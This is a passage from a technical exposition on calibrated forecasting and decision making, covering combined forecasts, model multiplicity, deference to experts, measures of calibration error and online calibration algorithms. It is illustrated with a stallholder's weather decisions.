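A forecast that is calibrated and scores better than the reference can still be worse to follow alone than to combine with the reference. In the ten-day example, the second forecaster (0%, 50% and 100%) is calibrated and calibeats the first. But of the six days on which the second announced 50%, the three on which the first announced 20% were all dry, and the three on which the first announced 80% were all wet. A stallholder who heard both would have known the weather on all ten days and paid 100, instead of the 160 she paid by following the second alone.

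These results answer Hullman's objection for any signal that the forecaster can see. The theorem holds even if the decision maker has other information, as long as the forecasts are calibrated given everything she knows. But one way to achieve complete calibeating is to run a separate calibrated procedure for each value of the signal, and Foster and Hart's bound on the squared calibration error has a term that grows in proportion to the number of values. Ten yes-or-no signals together have 1,024 possible values. A doctor's impression of a patient may also be hard to put into a form that a forecaster can use. And a forecaster who has the information may have reasons to withhold it.

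### Two calibrated forecasters who disagree

Suppose one calibrated forecaster gives a 60% chance of rain and another gives 10%. It can't rain on both 60% and 10% of the days with this pair of forecasts, so at least one figure is wrong for those days as a group. If the stallholder has both forecasters' records, she should look up how often it rained on past days with this pair of forecasts.

Sometimes an institution wants its models to agree. In *Reconciling Model Multiplicity for Downstream Decision Making*, Du, Ngo and Wu (2025) consider a hospital with two equally accurate models that recommend different treatments for the same patient. They prove that two models can both be decision calibrated and still disagree about what to do for a substantial share of patients. In a version of their example with round numbers, the hospital has 100 patients and treats those whose chance of illness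 is above 50%.

| Patients | Number ill | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 10 | 10 | 20% | 100% |
| 10 | 10 | 100% | 20% |
| 40 | 40 | 100% | 100% |

Both models are fully calibrated. Each gives 50 patients a 20% chance of being ill, and ten of them are. It gives 50 others a 100% chance, and all of them are ill. Following either model alone leaves ten ill patients untreated. Treating everyone to whom at least one model gives 100% would reach all 60 ill patients and nobody else.

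In 2023, Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein published a procedure for making two models' probabilities agree. It finds the cases on which the models differ substantially, shifts the more biased model's probabilities on those cases by their average error, and repeats. Both models become more accurate and end up agreeing on almost every case, but Du and colleagues show that following the corrected model can lead to worse decisions.

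Suppose two types of patient are equally common, and the first is never ill while the second always is. Model A gives them a 40% and a 20% chance of illness, and model B gives them 60% and 40%. Following model A means treating no one, which is right for half the patients. Model A's average forecast is 30% and the illness rate is 50%, so the procedure adds 20 points to each of its forecasts. The two models' forecasts are now identical, and model A's Brier score has improved from 0.40 to 0.36. But the hospital now treats all the healthy patients and none of the ill ones.

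Du and colleagues' own procedure, ReDCal, looks for disagreements about actions. It works in four steps:

1. Find the largest group of cases for which the models recommend two different actions and at least one model predicts a clear difference in loss between them.
2. Compare each model's predicted difference in loss with the real difference over the group, and select the model that is further off.
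3. Shift that model's forecasts for the group by their average error.
4. Recalibrate the model within the group until it is decision calibrated there, and start again.

The procedure stops when every such group is small. By then, both models' Brier scores are at least as good as before, and their decision losses have risen by at most a small amount that the user can set in advance. The fourth step enforces this limit, which is needed because the shift in the third step may lead to some other bad action.

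In the example with two types of patient, the models recommend different actions only for the first type, none of whom are ill. Model B's forecast of 60% is further off than Model A's, so ReDCal lowers it to 0%. Both models now recommend treating no one, and the procedure stops because it corrects forecasts only where the models recommend different actions. Model B leads to half as many mistakes as before, but both models are still wrong about every ill patient.

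Du and colleagues tested ReDCal on two image classifiers over 500 runs, each with 100 randomly chosen classes and a random loss function with ten actions. ReDCal reduced losses on new images more than the 2023 procedure did. It also reduced losses for models that had already been through decision calibration. Results were similar on the HAM10000 images of skin lesions. As in Zhao and colleagues' tests, the random loss functions lack the structure of real ones.

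### When to let an expert decide

Philosophers ask a version of this question that doesn't require a record: given what someone believes now, when should she let an expert's probabilities decide for her? Let *π* be her own probabilities and *P* the expert's, which she hasn't heard yet. The standard answer is a principle called *Reflection*:

$$\pi(\,\cdot\mid P=\rho)=\rho .$$

If the decision maker learns that the expert's probabilities are *ρ*, she should adopt them as her own. This requirement is the personal counterpart of calibration. Someone who satisfies it expects rain on 30% of the days when the forecast chance of rain is 30%.

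Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, object that Reflection fails for *modest* experts, who are not certain that they are the expert. For example, if "the expert" means the best forecaster in town, that forecaster may not be sure that she qualifies. Someone who learns what the expert's probabilities are becomes certain of something the expert is unsure of, and so can't consistently adopt all the expert's opinions.

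A popular repair, *New Reflection*, is to adopt the opinions that the expert would have after learning that fact:

$$\pi(\,\cdot\mid P=\rho)=\rho(\,\cdot\mid P=\rho).$$

New Reflection is too weak. Suppose rain and dry weather are equally likely, and the expert gives a 20% chance of rain if it is going to rain and 80% if it isn't. A listener who hears 20% becomes certain of rain, and the expert would too on learning that their own figure was 20%, so New Reflection holds. But if the expert places an even-money bet for the listener, the bet always loses.

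Dorst and colleagues propose a test based on decisions, which they call *Value*. An expert passes if, in every decision problem, the decision maker expects to do at least as well by following the expert's probabilities as by picking any option herself. A modest expert can pass this test. Suppose the expert gives rain 90% when it is going to rain and gives dry weather 80% when it is going to stay dry. Someone who starts at 50% would gladly let the expert make any decision about the weather.

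Their main theorem is that Value is equivalent to a condition called *Total Trust*. For every quantity *X* and every threshold *t*,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[X\mid \mathbb{E}_P[X]\ge t\big]\ge t .$$

If the decision maker learns that the expert's estimate of a quantity *X* is at least *t*, her own estimate of *X* must then also be at least *t*. Applying the condition to −*X* shows that if she learns the expert's estimate is at most *t*, hers must be at most *t*.

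One direction is easy to prove when there are only two options. Let *X* be the value of the first option minus the value of the second. The expert picks the first option when their estimate of *X* is at least zero. By Total Trust, the decision maker's own estimate of *X* in those cases is also at least zero, so she expects the expert's choice to be at least as good as the alternative. The same reasoning applies when the expert picks the second option. Problems with more options need a longer argument.

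The condition has to cover every quantity, because trust about individual events is not enough. In one of the paper's examples, a gamble pays 29, −3 or −13 depending on which of three possibilities is true. The listener gives these possibilities probabilities of 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27, so she expects to lose 0.26. She trusts the expert about every event, even conditional on other events. But whatever the expert's probabilities are, the expert will expect to gain at least 0.3 and will accept the gamble on her behalf.

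### Deference compared with no regret

Value compares the expert's choices with fixed options, so it corresponds to having no external regret in every decision problem. Reflection corresponds to the stronger requirement of having no forecast-level regret.

Suppose the stallholder expects future days to follow the altered log, in which it rains on 10% of the days with a 10% or 30% forecast and on 90% of the days with a 60% forecast. Reflection fails, because on hearing 30% she should believe 10%. Total Trust about rain still holds, because the frequency of rain is on the correct side of each threshold. It rains on 90% of the days with a forecast of at least 60%, on 42% of those with a forecast of at least 30%, and on 10% of those with a forecast of at most 30%.

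If she acts on her own prior probability of 26%, she pays 20 a day. If she lets the forecaster decide, she pays 15. She pays least, 12, if she hears the forecast and then acts on her own corrected probability. *local trust*, an essay on the website LessWrong based on Dorst and colleagues' paper, describes a similar case in which a listener hears an expert called Alice forecast 75% but moves only to 70%. The listener would still rather let Alice decide than rely on her own prior, but she does best by combining the two.

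This gap exists because the stallholder's payoffs depend only on the weather. If they can also depend on the forecast itself, and the expert is certain of being the expert, Value and Reflection are equivalent. For example, a bet might be available only on days with a 30% forecast, and pay 80 if it rains and −20 if it doesn't. According to the forecast, the bet gains 10 on average, so the forecaster would accept it for her. But it actually rains on only 10% of those days, so the bet loses 10 on average. A bet like this can be tied to any single forecast, so an expert she trusts with all such bets must satisfy Reflection.

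Dorst and colleagues also show that someone totally trusts an expert about a quantity if and only if she expects the expert's estimate to be at least as accurate as her own on every strictly proper measure. The Brier score is only one such measure, so a better expected Brier score doesn't guarantee total trust. It also doesn't show which of two calibrated forecasters suits a particular trader.

Value concerns what someone expects, so unlike the no-regret conditions, nobody can check it from a record of forecasts and outcomes alone. It also depends on what that person knows when handing over the decision. In the example with a constant 50% forecast, the stallholder is willing to let the forecaster decide if she hasn't yet looked at the sky. Once she sees that it is bright, her own probability of rain is 10%, and hearing the 50% forecast doesn't change it. Total Trust now fails, and she prefers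 to decide for herself. An overconfident stallholder would reason the same way even if a bright sky were no evidence about rain, so before deciding for herself, she should check how often it has rained on bright mornings with that forecast.

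## How much miscalibration costs and whether it can be checked

Real forecasts are only roughly calibrated, so before trusting a forecaster, a user wants to know how much she could lose from the miscalibration. She has to judge this from a limited record. If she acts on the exact figure she hears, no measure of miscalibration can both limit her loss and be reliably estimated from a sample, but a measure can do both if she rounds the figure first.

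### From forecast errors to losses

The most common measure is the *expected calibration error*, the average gap between the forecast and what happened:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_v\frac{n(v)}{T}\,\big|v-\bar y(v)\big| .$$

In the stallholder's altered log, the forecast was 20 points too high on 30% of the days and 30 points too low on another 20%, so the error is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.12. This figure is in units of probability and doesn't measure anyone's losses.

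Hu and Wu therefore define the *calibration decision loss* (CDL) as the largest swap regret that a decision maker with payoffs between 0 and 1 can suffer by trusting the forecasts. The decision maker may have any number of actions, including a separate one for each forecast, so the largest swap regret equals the largest forecast-level regret.

The calibration decision loss is at most twice the expected calibration error. By the earlier argument about nearly calibrated forecasts, someone who trusts a forecast loses at most 2*B* times the gap between forecast and frequency, where *B* is the difference between their best and worst payoffs. Here *B* is 1, so averaging the gaps over all days gives the bound.

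A lower bound comes from the earlier guessing task, whose swap regret is the calibration score *K*. (Adding 1 to its payoffs keeps them between 0 and 1.) An average squared gap is never less than the square of the average gap. Together,

$$\mathrm{ECE}^2\le K\le \mathrm{CDL}\le 2\,\mathrm{ECE}.$$

The stallholder's payoffs span 100, so an expected calibration error of 0.12 means trusting the altered forecasts costs her at most 24 a day. Her actual forecast-level regret was 3 a day.

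Two forecasters can have the same expected calibration error and do very different amounts of harm. Suppose it rains every day and the forecast is always 99%. The expected calibration error is 0.01, and someone who should act only when the chance of rain is above 99.5% never acts, though she should every day, so the calibration decision loss is of the same order. An example adapted from Hu and Wu divides 10,000 days into 100 equal groups, with rain on 0% of the days in the first group, 1% in the second, and so on up to 99%, and makes every forecast one point too high. The expected calibration error is again 0.01, but the calibration decision loss is at most 0.0008. A user with a threshold of 20.5% acts wrongly only on the days with a 21% forecast, because in the other 99 groups the forecast and the frequency are on the same side of her threshold. A user with more actions has more thresholds,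 but her payoffs are bounded, so she has less at stake at each. Hu and Wu's forecasting algorithm, which a later section describes, exploits this difference between the two measures.

### A sample in which no forecast occurs twice

In *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025) ask for two properties in a measure of miscalibration. A measure is *actionable* if a small value limits how much users can lose, and *testable* if a finite sample gives a reliable estimate of it. Both measures above are actionable. They are also testable if a forecaster uses only a few different probabilities, because a long record shows how often it rained after each one. A neural network may never give the same probability twice, so its forecasts can't be checked this way.

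The example from Bairaktari and colleagues in which apparent regret never falls below one ninth shows what goes wrong in that case. Suppose the chance of rain varies evenly between 1/3 and 2/3 from day to day, and the forecaster announces it exactly. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated. In a sample of *T* days, however, all the forecasts are different, so each group contains one day and its "frequency" of rain is 0 or 1. In the guessing task, the best rule in hindsight replaces each forecast with what happened that day, and

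$$\text{measured regret}=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(p_t-y_t)^2\ \ge\ \frac19,$$

because every forecast is at least a third away from both 0 and 1. As the sample grows, the measured regret settles near 0.24, while the true regret is zero.

No measure of miscalibration can both limit the regret of exact best responders and be testable. If a measure limits that regret for every distribution of forecasts and outcomes, it must be at least 1/9 on this sample, because a sample is itself such a distribution, with equal weight on each day. But a testable measure would have to approach zero as the sample grew, since the forecasts are calibrated.

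This argument assumes that the tester applies the measure directly to the sample, but a cleverer estimator would not solve the problem. Imagine two towns where every forecast is very close to 50%. In the first, the weather is a coin toss. In the second, the later decimal places of the forecast determine the weather, so that 50.0123% always means rain and 50.0124% always means sun, with no pattern that anyone could guess. If no forecast recurs, the two towns' records look alike. But *K* is about 0 in the first town and about 1/4 in the second, so any estimate must be wrong by at least 1/8 on average in one of them. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, state a theorem that gives the same figure for forecasts around 50%, at every sample size.

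Rossellini and colleagues conclude that a method of fitting forecasting models to data can guarantee a low expected calibration error for every distribution only by restricting its forecasts. When outcomes are genuinely uncertain, nearly all of its forecasts must usually come from a list of at most *n*² numbers, where *n* is the number of cases in the data. Ordinary logistic regression can't offer this guarantee because its forecasts vary continuously.

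### What bins hide

Most people who report a calibration error group similar forecasts into bins and compare the average forecast in each bin with how often the event happened. The result depends heavily on the number of bins. Chatterjee and Barber calculate the bias for a perfectly calibrated forecaster whose forecasts are spread evenly from 0 to 1. With one bin for every 20 days, the estimate of *K* averages about 0.008, as if the forecasts were typically off by 9 percentage points. A longer record doesn't reduce this average if the number of bins grows in proportion.

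Using too few bins has the opposite effect. In another of their examples, the forecast alternates between 20 points too low and 20 points too high, and the pattern repeats 25 times across the range. The true *K* is 0.04, but ten bins can reveal at most 0.016 of it, because errors of opposite sign cancel within each bin.

Their alternative, rankECE, uses no bins. It sorts the days by forecast, multiplies each day's error by that of the next day in the sorted order, and averages the products. If two neighbouring forecasts are almost equal, chance errors cancel on average, while a shared bias leaves a positive product. The expected result is never above *K* and falls short of it by at most (*V* + 1)/*n*, where *V* is the total amount by which the bias rises and falls across the range of forecasts. For the alternating forecaster and 10,000 days, the shortfall is at most 0.0021. In tests of four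 sentiment classifiers on Amazon reviews, rankECE came closer than binned estimates to a reference value computed from 50,000 reviews. But the user has to assume that *V* is moderate. In the town where the decimals determine the weather, *V* is enormous, and the rankECE estimate would be close to zero.

### Giving up part of the guarantee

*Distance from calibration*, which Błasiok and colleagues introduced in 2023, is the smallest average change that would make the forecasts calibrated. It can be tested, but someone who acts as if the forecasts were exactly correct can still do badly when the distance is small. Rossellini and colleagues give an example in which it rains on 75% of days, and the forecast is just under 75% on the wet days and just over 75% on the dry ones. A tiny shift would make every forecast 75%, which is calibrated. But someone who prepares for rain only when the forecast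 is above 75% makes the wrong choice every day, and would be right every day if she did the opposite.

Users can limit this damage by processing the forecasts before acting on them. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* shows that for forecasts at a distance *ε* from calibration, the right processing keeps the loss to the order of √*ε*, and that no processing does better. Checking this guarantee takes a lot of data because of the square root. The error in estimating it shrinks only as *T*^(−1/4), where *T* is the amount of data, so halving the error takes 16 times as much data.

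Rossellini and colleagues' own measure, *cutoff calibration error*, looks at ranges of forecasts:

$$\mathrm{Cutoff}=\max_{\text{intervals } I}\Big|\,\mathbb E\big[(Y-P)\,\mathbf 1\{P\in I\}\big]\Big| .$$

The altered log's error is 0.06, which comes from an interval containing either the 30% forecasts, with six too few wet days, or the 60% forecasts, with six too many. An interval containing both has no error because the two cancel out.

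The cutoff error limits how much a user with two actions could gain by applying a *monotone* rule to the forecast, meaning one that preserves the order of the forecasts. Such a rule only moves the user's threshold, so it changes her action on a single interval. Suppose it raises the stallholder's threshold from 20% to 35%. On days with a forecast between the two, she no longer pays 20 and instead risks losing 100. She gains only if it rains on less than 20% of those days. Since every forecast in the interval is at least 20%, the forecasts there would have to be too high on average, and the cutoff error limits how far they can exceed the frequency of rain. Rossellini and colleagues prove that the gain is at most twice the cutoff error, on a scale where a false alarm and a miss together cost 1. For the stallholder, this limit is 12 a day.

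They defend the restriction to monotone rules by appeal to common sense, since nobody would carry an umbrella only when the chance of rain is between 20% and 50%. Common sense can be wrong here, because on the stallholder's bright mornings in the 80-day record, it rained less often after a forecast of 50% than after 30%. Bairaktari and colleagues object that monotone rules overlook systematic over- and underconfidence. That seems too harsh, since correcting an overconfident forecaster means pulling every forecast towards the middle, which keeps the forecasts in the same order. But monotone rules can't exploit errors that change sign between neighbouring forecasts.

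How much this matters depends on the number of actions. For a yes-or-no outcome, each best-response region is an interval, so the cutoff error limits the bias over every region for every user. By the earlier bound, swap regret is at most twice the number of actions times the cutoff error. This is useful with two or three actions but gives no limit for someone with a continuum of actions. Bairaktari and colleagues prove that however she processes the forecasts, a cutoff error of *ε* can leave her with swap regret of the order of *ε*^(2/3). They credit ChatGPT Pro with finding the exponent and the proof.

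*Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* shows that the worst loss is hard to estimate from any sample, even when it is measured only against smooth reinterpretations, in which similar forecasts keep similar meanings. A smooth reinterpretation can still move forecasts slightly above or below a decision threshold, reversing the user's action from one forecast to the next.

Cutoff error is much easier to estimate. With 95% confidence, the estimate from *n* cases is within about 22/√*n* of the truth, whatever the distribution. The constant is very conservative. Guaranteeing an estimate within 0.1 of the truth takes about 50,000 cases, although in the experiments below, estimates from 1,000 cases typically varied by only about 0.015.

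### Rounding before acting

The impossibility applies to people who best-respond to the exact forecast. Bairaktari and colleagues keep the full set of swap rules but have the user round the forecast to a multiple of 1/*m* and best-respond to the rounded figure.

Her swap regret is at most twice the expected calibration error of the rounded forecasts, by the bound derived above. Estimating that calibration error involves two errors. Rounding moves each forecast by up to 1/*m*, and chance moves the frequency of rain in each bin by about √(*m*/*T*), because each of the *m* bins holds about *T*/*m* days. The two errors are equal when *m* is about *T*^(1/3), which makes the overall error about *T*^(−1/3). With 1,000 days, that means ten bins and an error of roughly 0.1.

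Their new measure, *soft-binned calibration decision loss* (SCDL), gets more from the same data. It rounds each forecast up or down at random, with probabilities that leave its average unchanged. On a grid of 32nds, a forecast of 30% becomes 9/32 on 40% of occasions and 10/32 on the rest. Let *π*ⱼ be the share of days with a rounded forecast of *j*/*m*, let *q*ⱼ be the frequency of rain on them, and write (*x*)₊ for *x* if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Then

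$$\mathrm{SCDL}_m=\max_{0\le i\le m}\Big[\sum_{j\le i}\pi_j\Big(q_j-\tfrac{i+1}{m}\Big)_+ +\sum_{j>i}\pi_j\Big(\tfrac{i}{m}-q_j\Big)_+\Big].$$

Each *i* stands for a user whose threshold lies between *i*/*m* and (*i* + 1)/*m*. The first sum covers days when she didn't act although rain was frequent enough to justify it, and the second covers days when she acted although it wasn't. The final measure chooses the grid that best balances this loss against the coarseness of the rounding:

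$$\mathrm{SCDL}=\min_{m=2,4,8,\dots}\ \max\{\mathrm{SCDL}_m,\ 1/m\}.$$

The improvement arises because binned calibration error adds up the chance errors from every bin, while a user with a given threshold is harmed only by errors in bins near it. The same fact made the two forecasters with equal expected calibration errors so different. For calibrated forecasts, counting only the nearby bins reduces the sampling error from about √(*m*/*T*) to about *m*/*T*, which allows a finer grid, with *m* near √*T*.

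| Measure | Protection | Estimation error after *T* cases |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration decision loss | Full, for exact best response | Does not shrink |
| Square root of distance from calibration | Full, after processing the forecast | About *T*^(−1/4) |
| Cutoff calibration error | Against monotone rules only | About *T*^(−1/2) |
| Binned calibration error | Full, after rounding | About *T*^(−1/3) |
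| Soft-binned loss | Full, after rounding | At most about *T*^(−1/2) log *T* |

The last row is for calibrated forecasts; in general, the logarithm is raised to the power 3/2. No measure with full protection can beat *T*^(−1/2), because even with a fair coin, the share of heads in *T* tosses typically differs from one half by about that much. But the logarithm matters at realistic sample sizes. If all the hidden constants were 1, the soft-binned rate would beat the binned one only after about 24 million cases, so the practical case for the new measure depends on experiments.

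Bairaktari and colleagues simulated an event whose probability was a mixture of a straight line and a U-shaped curve. They fitted a logistic regression to 500 cases and estimated the regression's calibration error from 1,000. The regression fits well when the probability follows the straight line and worse as the U-shaped share grows. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of each estimate.

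| U-shaped share | Cutoff error | Binned error, ten bins | Soft-binned loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.030 ± 0.012 | 0.043 ± 0.011 | 0.016 ± 0.003 |
| 0.5 | 0.068 ± 0.016 | 0.117 ± 0.015 | 0.036 ± 0.006 |
| 0.8 | 0.110 ± 0.016 | 0.140 ± 0.054 | 0.080 ± 0.014 |
| 1 | 0.136 ± 0.015 | 0.064 ± 0.065 | 0.076 ± 0.034 |

The soft-binned loss varied least in the first three rows, but its values were also smaller. Relative to its size, the cutoff error varied slightly less than the soft-binned loss in the third row and much less in the fourth.

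They also compared each measure, over 200 random mixtures, with the swap regret of a user who had a threshold of 35% and did not round. All three measures in the table tracked her regret closely. When they reversed the forecasts, announcing 80% for 20%, the binned error still tracked her regret closely, the soft-binned loss tracked it moderately, and the cutoff error no longer tracked it. So the binned error was the best guide to this user's regret, even though its guarantee has the weaker rate.

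### What the stallholder can check

A user who knows the soft-binned loss (SCDL) chooses a power of two, *m*, such that the loss lies between 1/*m* and 2/*m*. If she rounds the forecasts to multiples of 1/*m* and best-responds, her swap regret is at most 2 SCDL + 2/*m*. In the altered log, the loss is 0.049 and *m* is 32, so the bound is 0.16, or 16 a day on the stallholder's scale. Her actual swap regret was zero. The bound is loose because it has to hold for every user with the same range of payoffs. With only 100 days of data, she would also have to allow for sampling error.

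Rounding costs her little if the forecasts are good. When the true chance of rain is 19%, she may round it up to 7/32, about 22%, and pay 20 for a cover when going without one would cost her 19 on average. Rounding can cause such a mistake only when the forecast is within 1/32 of her threshold, and the mistake never costs more than about 3 a day.

By rounding, she loses any information in the discarded decimals. The guarantee compares her with rules that swap her actions, not with rules that use the original forecasts. In the town where the distant decimals determine the weather, she would round every forecast to 50% and have almost no swap regret, while someone who could decode the decimals would never be caught in the rain. But she could not have learned which town she was in from a record in which each forecast appears only once.

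## How to produce forecasts that are safe to follow

A forecaster who understands nothing about the weather can still guarantee calibrated forecasts of it by randomising, as Foster and Vohra proved in 1998. Without randomising, there is always some sequence of outcomes that would make the forecasts badly wrong. *Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022) reports that many journal editors rejected Foster and Vohra's paper without review, saying that the result "cannot be true", and that it was published seven years after the technical report.

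### Why the forecaster has to randomise

Suppose the forecaster uses a fixed rule to turn the past record into today's forecast. An adversary who knows the rule can work out the forecast in advance, then make it rain if the forecast is below 50% and keep it dry otherwise. Among days with the same forecast, the frequency of rain then differs from the forecast by at least 50 percentage points, however long the record. A more sophisticated fixed rule fails in the same way, because the adversary can compute its forecasts too.

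If the forecaster draws the forecast at random, the adversary has to choose the weather without knowing which forecast was drawn. In an example adapted from *Stronger Calibration Lower Bounds via Sidestepping* (Qiao and Valiant, 2020), the days with a 30% forecast have so far had two fewer wet days than forecast, and the days with a 40% forecast have had two more. The forecaster tosses a coin to choose between 30% and 40%.

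| Weather | Change in total error if the forecast is 30% | Change if it is 40% | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wet | −0.7 | +0.6 | −0.05 |
| Dry | +0.3 | −0.4 | −0.05 |

The total error falls on average whatever the adversary does. If the past errors were the other way round, the same coin toss would raise the total by 0.05 on average. This increase is half the distance between the two forecasts, so a forecaster can make it as small as they like by spacing the forecasts more closely.

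### A proof that a safe strategy exists

Hart's own 1995 proof starts with an easier task, in which the forecaster knows the adversary's strategy. The strategy may be random, but it fixes the chance of rain each day, given everything that has happened so far. The forecaster rounds that chance to the nearest 10% and announces it, so a forecast of 70% means the chance was between 65% and 75%. Over many such days, the frequency of rain should be within five points of the average chance, and therefore within ten points of the forecast.

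For each strategy of the adversary, then, the forecaster has a reply that keeps the error to about 10%. But the forecaster doesn't know the adversary's strategy and needs a single strategy that works against all of them. Having a reply to each doesn't generally mean that one exists, just as, in Hart's example, every child has a mother but no woman is the mother of all children. Here it does exist, because of von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928. If two players each have finitely many strategies and may randomise among them, a player who commits first can guarantee as good an expected result as one who replies. So some randomised strategy keeps the forecaster's expected error to about 10% against every adversary.

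This proof doesn't construct the strategy. Several published procedures do, and Hart names the one in Foster and Hart's 2021 paper as the simplest.

### How long full calibration takes

The proof also gives a rate. If the forecaster uses *N* evenly spaced forecasts for *T* days, Hart's bound on the expected calibration error is

$$\frac{1}{2N}+\frac12\sqrt{\frac{N}{T}} .$$

The first term comes from rounding and the second from luck. Using more forecasts reduces the rounding error but leaves fewer days for each forecast. When *T* = *N*³, the two terms are equal and the bound is 1/*N*. So the forecaster can guarantee an average error of 10% after 1,000 days and 1% after a million.

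Researchers usually multiply this average by *T*, which gives the number of wet days by which the record is off, summed over all the forecasts. The classical upper bound on this total is of order *T*^(2/3). The classical lower bound is of order √*T*, because an adversary can decide each day's weather by tossing a fair coin, and the number of heads typically differs from *T*/2 by about that much.

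Better lower bounds are hard to prove because a forecaster can cancel old errors with deliberately wrong forecasts later. Suppose the weather is a coin toss for 100 days, certain rain for the next 100 and certain sun for the last 100. If the forecaster announces 50% throughout the first period and only 45 days are wet, its 50% forecasts are five wet days short. Announcing 50% on ten days when rain is certain cancels the error. Qiao and Valiant's adversary tries to prevent this by changing the chance of rain. After too many wet days at 50%, it raises the chance to 75%, so that announcing 50% again makes the error worse, and after too few it lowers the chance to 25%. An adversary can't keep every error from being cancelled for long, but a more elaborate version that preserves a large share of them forces a total error of order *T*^0.528.

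Qiao and Valiant analysed repairs by reducing the problem to a game played with plus and minus signs on a row of cells. *Breaking the $T^{2/3}$ Barrier for Sequential Calibration* (Dagan, Golowich and colleagues, 2024) lets players use a cell more than once and shows that this version of the game yields both better forecasters and better lower bounds. In each round, the first player points at an empty cell. The second player may erase minus signs to its left and plus signs to its right, and then has to write a sign in the cell. The cells stand for ranges of forecasts from low to high, and a plus sign marks a forecast that has proved too low. The forecaster can repair that error by repeating the forecast on a day with a lower chance of rain, which is why the second player can erase a plus when the first points at a cell further left.

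Dagan and colleagues found a way for the second player to keep the number of surviving signs well below the number of cells. This brought the total error below *T*^(2/3) for the first time, though they didn't calculate by how much. They also raised the lower bound to *T*^0.54389, using an adversary who ignores the forecasts.

Dagan and colleagues proved their upper bound using the minimax theorem, which showed that a forecaster achieving it exists but not how to construct one. Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound*, constructs one that needs about *T*^3.5 steps of computation. Dai and Fishelson (2026), in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$*, give the first explicit exponent for the bound, 0.662942.

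| Result | Total calibration error | Increase in days that would halve the average error |
|---|---|---|
| Foster and Vohra, upper bound | *T*^0.667 | 8 times |
| Dai and Fishelson, upper bound | *T*^0.663 | 7.8 times |
| Dagan and colleagues, lower bound | *T*^0.544 | 4.6 times |
| Qiao and Valiant, lower bound | *T*^0.528 | 4.3 times |
| Coin tosses, lower bound | *T*^0.5 | 4 times |

If the hidden constants are equal, the new exponent lowers the upper bound by only about 5% after a million days. The improvement matters because it shows that the classical rate was not a natural limit.

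The number of forecasts needed to reach a given average error rises steeply with the number of possible outcomes. *Improved Multi-Dimensional Forecasting for Swap Regret* (Rivkin, Deo-Campo Vuong and colleagues, 2026) gives the classical rate for *d* + 1 outcomes as *T*^((*d*+1)/(*d*+2)), so reaching an average error of *ε* takes about (1/*ε*)^(*d*+2) forecasts. For a skin lesion with seven possible diagnoses, an average error of 0.1 would take about 100 million cases.

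*High dimensional online calibration in polynomial time* (Peng, 2025) reduced this exponential growth to a power of the number of outcomes. The method uses a set of sub-forecasters, each of which splits the record into blocks of a different length and reports how often every outcome has occurred so far in its current block. Every day, the forecaster picks one sub-forecaster at random and announces its frequencies as the forecast. If past frequencies are poor forecasts at one block length, the outcomes within shorter blocks must be less varied than those in the longer block. Variety, which Peng measures by entropy, can't keep falling, so past frequencies must forecast well at most block lengths.

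The power is very large, however, because the method needs about *n*^(1/*ε*²) days for *n* outcomes, ignoring logarithms in the exponent. If the hidden constants were 1, Peng's settings would beat the classical rate at an error of 0.1 only with more than about 3,000 outcomes, and both methods would then need more than 10^3,000 days. Peng proves that every method needs at least about *n*^(log(1/*ε*)) days, so high accuracy with many outcomes always takes a long time. *High-Dimensional Calibration from Swap Regret* (2025) strengthens this bound by showing that the number of days needed can grow exponentially in a power of 1/*ε*.

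### Removing bias only where it matters

A decision maker doesn't need fully calibrated forecasts, because low bias over each of her best-response regions already limits her swap regret. Noarov and colleagues designed an algorithm that produces forecasts with low bias on any list of *events*. An event is a rule that selects days based on the forecast and anything else the forecaster knows beforehand.

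1. Before the first day, choose the events. To protect one follower, use her best-response regions. To protect several, list the regions of all of them.
2. Keep two running scores for each event and each entry of the forecast. One adds up *p* − *y* over the days in the event, where *p* is the forecast and *y* the outcome, so it rises when the forecasts are too high. The other adds up *y* − *p*.
3. Each morning, turn the scores into weights that add up to 1, giving much larger weights to higher scores.
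4. Find a probability distribution over forecasts for which the weighted sum of the day's changes in the scores is, on average, at most about zero whatever the outcome.
5. Draw a forecast from this distribution and announce it. Everyone best-responds, the outcome occurs, and the scores change.

The third step uses multiplicative weights, a standard tool from online learning for a gambler who follows the advice of several *experts*. The tool multiplies each expert's weight by a factor that depends on that expert's latest gain. A gambler who spreads bets according to these weights earns nearly as much over time as the best single expert. Noarov and colleagues treat the biases as the experts' earnings. The forecaster keeps the gambler's earnings close to zero every day, so the best expert can't have earned much either, and all the biases must be small.

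The fourth step is always possible, again by the minimax theorem. A forecaster who knew the outcome could announce it and leave every score unchanged. The theorem therefore guarantees that some distribution over forecasts does as well without that knowledge, apart from a small rounding error. This game is small enough to solve because it covers a single day, unlike the game in Hart's argument, which covers the whole record.

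The stallholder's case is simple enough to solve by hand. She goes without a cover when the forecast is below 20% and hires one when it is 20% or more, so there are two events and four scores. We take the difference between the two weights for each event.

If the forecasts below 20% have been too high on balance, the forecaster announces 0%, which cannot be too high. If the forecasts of 20% or more have been too low on balance, the forecaster announces 100%, which cannot be too low. The only other possibility is that the low forecasts have been too low and the high ones too high. Suppose the differences in weight are then 0.3 for the low forecasts and 0.5 for the high ones. The forecaster announces a figure just under 20% with probability 5/8 and exactly 20% with probability 3/8. Treating both figures as 0.2, the weighted sum is

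$$\tfrac58\times0.3\,(y-0.2)+\tfrac38\times0.5\,(0.2-y)=0,$$

both when it rains (*y* = 1) and when it doesn't (*y* = 0).

With more actions, each region still has one forecast that is best for the forecaster whatever the outcome. If the regions don't overlap, the forecaster only has to find the right mixture of these forecasts, which is a linear programming problem. If they overlap, the forecaster can simulate many rounds of play between the two sides and draw from the forecasts used in the simulation.

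For *m* events, *d* entries in the forecast and *T* days, Noarov and colleagues prove that the expected size of the total bias in each entry, over the days in an event *E*, is at most a constant times

$$\ln(2dmT)+\sqrt{\ln(2dmT)\,n_E},$$

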